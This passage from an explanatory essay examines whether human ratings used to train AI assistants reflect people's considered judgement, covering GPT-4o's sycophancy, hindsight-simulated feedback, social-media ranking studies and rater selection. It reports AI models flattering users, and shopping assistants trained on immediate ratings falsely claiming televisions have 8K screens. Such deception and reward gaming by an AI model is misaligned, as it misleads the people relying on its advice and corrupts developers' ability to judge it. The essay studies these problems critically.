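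Votes cast after the release would gradually correct this kind of luck, but not a shared liking for emojis or long answers, which new voters would probably have too. Singh and colleagues also found that a few large companies received much more of Arena's voting data than others, and that training on such data can greatly improve results on a similar test. Arena disputed parts of the study and defended private testing as a way for developers to learn which version people prefer.

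### The defenders' reply

Defenders of ratings can reply that these failures come from too much training or too little checking, and that moderate training works. Both of Gao's curves rise before they fall. Human raters judged that light training improved Stiennon's models. They gave the larger final model's summaries 7 out of 7 about 45% of the time, compared with 20% for a model of the same size that had only imitated human examples and 23% for summaries written by people. The trained models also did better on accuracy, coherence and coverage, which raters scored separately.

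This is a good reason to expect some benefit from training on ratings, but a developer can't use it to decide when to stop. If the error is in the reward model, asking people again will reveal the peak, as it did for the summaries. But if raters share the error, their approval can keep rising after the point where they would, on reflection, start to think less of the outputs. Approval and considered judgement are probably close for summaries of short posts, because a rater can read the whole post and check the summary, but they may be far apart for a business plan.

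Defenders can also point out that OpenAI noticed the fault in GPT-4o and began to reverse it within four days of starting the release. User feedback helped reveal the problem, which the earlier test had missed. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each week, and their reactions over several days contained more information than a small trial. However, the sycophancy was unusually blatant, and a milder version might have gone unnoticed both in the trial and after release. Cheng and her colleagues found that other models of the time also sided with users much more often than people did.

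Developers can reduce sycophancy once they measure it directly. In its GPT-5 safety report, published in August 2025, OpenAI said the new model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test that the company designed and ran itself, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o (lower is better). When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT that month, many users complained that the new model seemed cold, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Some of the users who complained may have missed being flattered, while others may have valued harmless warmth, but the complaints alone aren't enough to distinguish the two groups.

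## Whether better ratings can close the gap

Reformers accept that ratings can mislead but blame how developers collect them. Developers might get closer to people's considered judgement by asking at a better time, asking a better question or choosing better-prepared people. In *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023), Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues argue that algorithms learn people's preferences from their behaviour, so they get the preferences wrong when psychological biases affect that behaviour. They conclude that designers need to draw on psychology.

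### Asking after the outcome

When a customer rates a shopping assistant at the end of a conversation, he doesn't yet know whether the television he chose has the 8K screen he asked for. His rating depends partly on what he expects, which the assistant has just influenced. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that training on such ratings rewards an assistant for raising expectations, whether or not the product meets them.

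A developer could ask customers to rate the assistant's advice again once they have seen how it turned out, for example after a television they bought has arrived. That would slow down training, and with medical or financial advice it would mean letting people suffer the consequences of bad answers. Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences instead. The assistant advises a customer, the customer decides what to buy, and a second model predicts what the customer would discover afterward. The rater sees this simulated outcome before giving a rating, and the assistant trains on the ratings in the usual way.

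The simulation can help even when it is inaccurate. Suppose a television has a 30% chance of suiting the customer, and the simulator estimates 50%. A customer who has just heard an enthusiastic sales pitch might estimate 95%. A better pitch would raise the customer's estimate further, but it wouldn't change the simulator's, because the conversation isn't part of its input. The assistant therefore gains nothing by exaggerating, though it could still learn to recommend products that the simulator overrates.

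Liang and colleagues used no human ratings in training. An open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters served as the customer, the judge and the simulator. They trained some assistants on its immediate ratings and others on ratings it gave after seeing the outcome. With immediate ratings, simulated customers became steadily more satisfied while their purchases got worse. In one example, none of the three televisions on offer had an 8K screen. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the assistant trained on the later ratings told the customer that none did.

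The researchers then tested two of the trained assistants with 200 people. Each person received a product requirement, such as an 8K screen. They questioned one of the assistants, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The researchers also scored each decision, giving 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. The score for a suitable product was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable option cost $800 scored 0.8.

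| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (buyers returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

The 0.05 difference in immediate ratings in the first row could easily be chance, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to choose the assistant that served customers far better. Liang and colleagues found that immediate ratings of the hindsight-trained assistant were related to how well people's decisions turned out, but they found no significant relationship for the other assistant.

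The benefits of training with hindsight extended beyond shopping. On one set of factual questions, the original model scored 0.41, the version trained with hindsight 0.52 and the version trained on immediate ratings 0.38. The effect was much smaller on a sycophancy test, where lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.685, the hindsight version 0.667 and the immediate-ratings version 0.700.

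Shopping for a television with one stated requirement is an easy case, because a table of product features shows whether the purchase was a mistake. Even here, buyers learned in hindsight only whether the product met the requirement, not whether a cheaper one would have, and people who bought nothing learned nothing more. An assistant could therefore have talked someone into overpaying, or out of a good purchase, without losing any approval. Predicting how a bakery will be doing in a year would be much harder for a simulator. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

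Asking later also doesn't help if people never discover that an answer misled them. Most of the Claude users who adopted a false belief still held it at the end of the conversation, and a simulated outcome would change their minds only if it contained the evidence they lacked. A later rating may also reflect the assistant's influence on the person. Lerman points out that repeated exposure to an algorithm's choices can reshape people's values, so someone who has relied on a flattering assistant for a year may come to expect good advice to be flattering.

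Companies can also track what people do over time instead of relying on what they say. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop with people from seven large platforms and collects related public and leaked evidence. In one experiment, Facebook removed some of its penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube began to rank sensational videos lower, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

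A short test would have favoured the clickbait and the sensational videos. But continued use is also an imperfect guide to people's considered judgement, because they return to an app out of habit as well as because they value it, and many choose to limit their use when an app lets them.

### Asking what people want to see

Another possible fix is to ask people directly what they want. Social media companies rank posts mainly by engagement, meaning clicks, replies, viewing time and similar behaviour. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by what users say they want.

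In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. The researchers used the recent tweets as a baseline because people had chosen whom to follow, so the difference between the two sets shows what the algorithm added.

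Participants liked the algorithm's selection slightly more than the baseline overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger and more hostility towards the other political side, and reading them made people feel worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. By that measure, it was giving people what they wanted, but participants said they didn't want its selection of political tweets.

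Milli and colleagues then took the 20 or so tweets each person had judged and picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, and less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection, so apparently many users objected to hostility when it was aimed at them.

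These results come from a small pool of tweets, and Twitter's algorithm had chosen about half of it. People might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. The researchers also tried a version that favoured less hostile tweets when a user wanted two tweets equally. It showed people far fewer attacks on the other side without showing them more of their own side's tweets. However, the users didn't ask for this change. The researchers made it because they consider hostility bad.

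Five of the seven large platforms at the workshop already ask questions of this kind, in surveys about individual posts or videos, such as whether a post was worth the user's time. They can survey only a tiny fraction of what people see, so they train a model to predict how each user would answer about everything else. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers, although better predictions were sometimes possible. Given two posts, a model with a correlation that weak would pick the one the user rates higher only about 56% of the time. A better question may therefore lose much of its advantage when a system acts on predicted answers.

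The wording of a question also affects the answers. Participants in the workshop had found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and whether it would make people angry, and between asking whether you like a post and whether it is good for the world. People mostly answer 4 or 5 on five-point scales, so YouTube used a scale with four favourable options out of five, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

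This lets a company choose the question that produces the answer it wants. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms have tried different wordings to find questions whose answers match their existing measures of quality, and that a company could use an innocuous question to justify demoting posts for more controversial reasons. The results may still be good for users. When Facebook used predicted answers to its "worth your time" question to rank political posts in a 15-day test, views of misinformation fell by 12%. But users who said a post wasn't worth their time may not have realised they were helping to set policy on misinformation.

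### Working back from behaviour to wants

A developer could also try to infer what people want from their behaviour. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks itself. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he has always bought small bags. Because he finishes every bag, the pantry starts ordering large ones. It has predicted his behaviour correctly, but he now eats more Doritos than he wants to. More data on his eating would improve the predictions but leave him no better off.

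They compare the problem to sonar. A submarine commander knows only when echoes return and must use the physics of sound in water to calculate distances from those times. Similarly, they argue, developers need psychology to infer preferences from clicks and purchases. By preferences, they mean what people would choose with more deliberation.

One method is to compare behaviours that involve different amounts of thought. Kleinberg et al. cite an audit of two Facebook algorithms. One ranks friends' posts and learns from users' quick reactions. For white users in the United States, it ranked posts by black friends lower than posts by white friends, and the reverse for black users, even after the researchers accounted for how interesting users found the content. When asked, users said they valued both groups' posts equally. The other suggests new friends, whom people choose more carefully, and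 it didn't show the same bias. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

This suggests that the quick reactions contained a bias that users didn't endorse. A company could therefore give more weight to the slower behaviour, or survey a few users and apply what it learns to similar users and posts. Search engines have made a simpler correction. People tend to click results near the top of the page even when better ones are further down, so search engines discount some of those clicks.

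But comparing fast and slow reactions doesn't show what people would want if they thought for even longer. Suppose a flattering answer beats a frank one by 3 points among raters who take five seconds, and by 2 points among raters who take 30 seconds. If the lead shrinks by a point each time raters take six times as long, it will be gone at 18 minutes. If it shrinks by a third each time, the flattering answer will still be ahead by about 0.9 points at 18 minutes, and will never lose its lead entirely. Both patterns fit the two measurements. Kleinberg et al. acknowledge that researchers can't tell from data alone which such pattern is right, and that the mathematical models of psychology they would need mostly don't exist yet.

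*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. The paper proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

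The man who approves of the flattering verdict on his bakery plan may want flattery and be good at getting it. He may instead want sound advice but have a weakness for praise, or he may hate praise and always do the opposite of what he wants. Even if a system watched him for the rest of his life, it could find a planner (a model of how his wants lead to his choices) to fit each account.

One would normally reject the last account as far-fetched, and scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help. A program saying that people want exactly what they do can be shorter than one that lists their real biases. A description that reverses a person's wants and planning is also about as short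 as the correct one. Anyone who infers wants from behaviour therefore has to add an assumption that can't come from observation, for example that a choice made with more time and information is a better guide.

Reformers can reply that ordinary training on ratings makes such an assumption too. The Bradley–Terry formula treats people as choosing the better answer with some random error, and nothing in the ratings shows that the error is random. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions. Most people would say that the owner of the pantry wants fewer Doritos, because he deliberately bought small bags. They would probably agree less about someone who wants to see fewer tweets from the other political side. People in Milli's study still expressed that preference when asked directly, whereas the bias in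 the Facebook audit went away under direct questioning.

### Helping raters and choosing them

The man with the bakery plan might have rated the flattering answer lower if someone had pointed out the missing rent. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to point out errors in computer code to raters. Contractors inserted bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug, so the researchers knew which bugs a good critique should find.

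The trained critic caught more bugs than people paid to review the code. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, people preferred the critic's comments to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in answers from ChatGPT's training data that raters had marked as flawless. It sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with the critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, and found about as many real bugs.

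This is a promising remedy for errors that raters make because they overlook something. But the critic also learned from human ratings of its critiques, so it could in principle learn to write criticism that is convincing instead of correct. Researchers can check for this using bugs they inserted themselves, because they know where those bugs are, but they can't as easily insert a known mistake into advice about a marriage. Raters may also still favor praise after reading a critique, so the man could learn about the rent and still prefer the answer that called his plan bold.

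Raters also need to know how capable the system they are rating is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly. A rater who assumes that it will drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and training on that preference could send a car that drives only moderately well off the cliff.

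In a simple case, the damage from a rater's mistake has a proven limit. If a rater overestimates or underestimates the value of one action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a 1-point mistake can lead to a loss of up to 10 points, because the system may face the same choice repeatedly. In an experiment, Dandekar and colleagues used simple prompts to change participants' beliefs about a system's abilities, and their preferences changed too. Developers could use such prompts to correct raters' beliefs, but the result also shows that what a developer tells raters can change their ratings.

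Another option is to hire people who know the subject. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers published in 2025, OpenAI had 262 doctors write more than 48,000 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations. A doctor can see that an answer has left out a dangerous drug interaction, which most patients would miss. But experts make predictable mistakes too. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. An algorithm trained on their diagnoses will learn those errors unless its data include how long each radiologist had been working. Doctors also can't tell from their medical training whether a patient would accept worse side effects in return for a longer life.

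Developers can also drop raters who contradict themselves, since their ratings may contain little information, but this can unintentionally change which view is in the majority. Suppose 60 of 100 raters are lenient about an answer and 40 are strict. If half the lenient raters and nine tenths of the strict ones pass a consistency test, 30 lenient and 36 strict raters remain, so most are now strict. A similar shift could have happened with the raters Ghafouri and colleagues studied, because the less consistent ones were more lenient on average.

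Any selection of raters affects whose preferences the ratings reflect. Experts differ from patients in more than their knowledge, and people who have time to write careful comments differ from people who don't. Developers lose nothing by excluding people who get a question wrong if it has a correct answer, but when they select raters to judge how blunt an assistant should be, they are deciding whose taste to follow.

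### Relying less on ratings

Developers can also reduce the influence of ratings instead of improving them. After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, as it already did with other safety risks. It committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions, even when a trial with users looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and said it might let volunteers try some models early and give feedback.

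OpenAI still called thumbs ratings "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. It's reasonable to trust a thumbs-down more than a thumbs-up, since a user who approves of an answer may have missed a fault in it. But users can also give an honest answer a thumbs-down because they didn't want to hear it.

OpenAI went further that August in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, saying it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, not just whether people liked an answer at the time. It also said that ChatGPT shouldn't tell someone whether to leave a partner, but should ask questions and help the person think it through.

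Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses the same conflict. It says technology can easily serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, and that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to do this. Claude should avoid flattering people or encouraging them to rely on it when this isn't in their interest. The constitution accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it.

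This standard is close to considered judgement. But Claude usually can't ask people what they would think after reflection, so it has to guess. Even with a written principle, Anthropic needs a way to measure how good those guesses are and reward the good ones. In Sharma's tests, a reward model that Anthropic had trained partly for honesty and harmlessness didn't steer Claude away from disempowering answers.

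Checkable outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests, avoid some of this uncertainty. Parts of less technical answers can also be checked. A rubric for business advice could give credit for noticing that a plan leaves out a major cost, such as rent, and an assistant trained on it would gain less reward for ignoring the omission. But the rubric's author has to think of that mistake in advance, and the rubric can't establish how much encouragement should accompany the bad news.

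Someone also has to write the principles a model is trained to follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI system, then trained a model on the result. Roughly half of the ideas in the public's rules were also in the rules Anthropic's staff had written. This gave the public more say, but the votes were also ratings. They may be more carefully considered than a thumbs-up, because people were judging general rules rather than answers to their own questions. But people can easily vote for honesty in general and then dislike an honest answer about their own business.

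A company that overrides users' approval also risks paternalism. OpenAI's rule about break-ups would frustrate many of the people in *LLMs as Oracles*, most of whom wanted an assistant to give direction at least half the time. Anthropic's constitution tries to guard against this by warning Claude not to be condescending about people's ability to make their own decisions. An assistant can mention the missing rent without being paternalistic, because the man is still free to open his bakery. If it refused to help with the plan until he had found a partner, it would be making his decision for him.

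Companies could let users choose how frank an assistant is, but few people change similar settings on social media. Most of the platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of users adjusted how their feeds were ranked, apart from choosing whom to follow. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an internal Meta document about a setting that hides like counts. When users had to turn it on, 0.72% did, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on. About a third of users therefore seem to have accepted whichever default they got, so a company that offered both a frank and a reassuring assistant would still be choosing for many users when it set the default.
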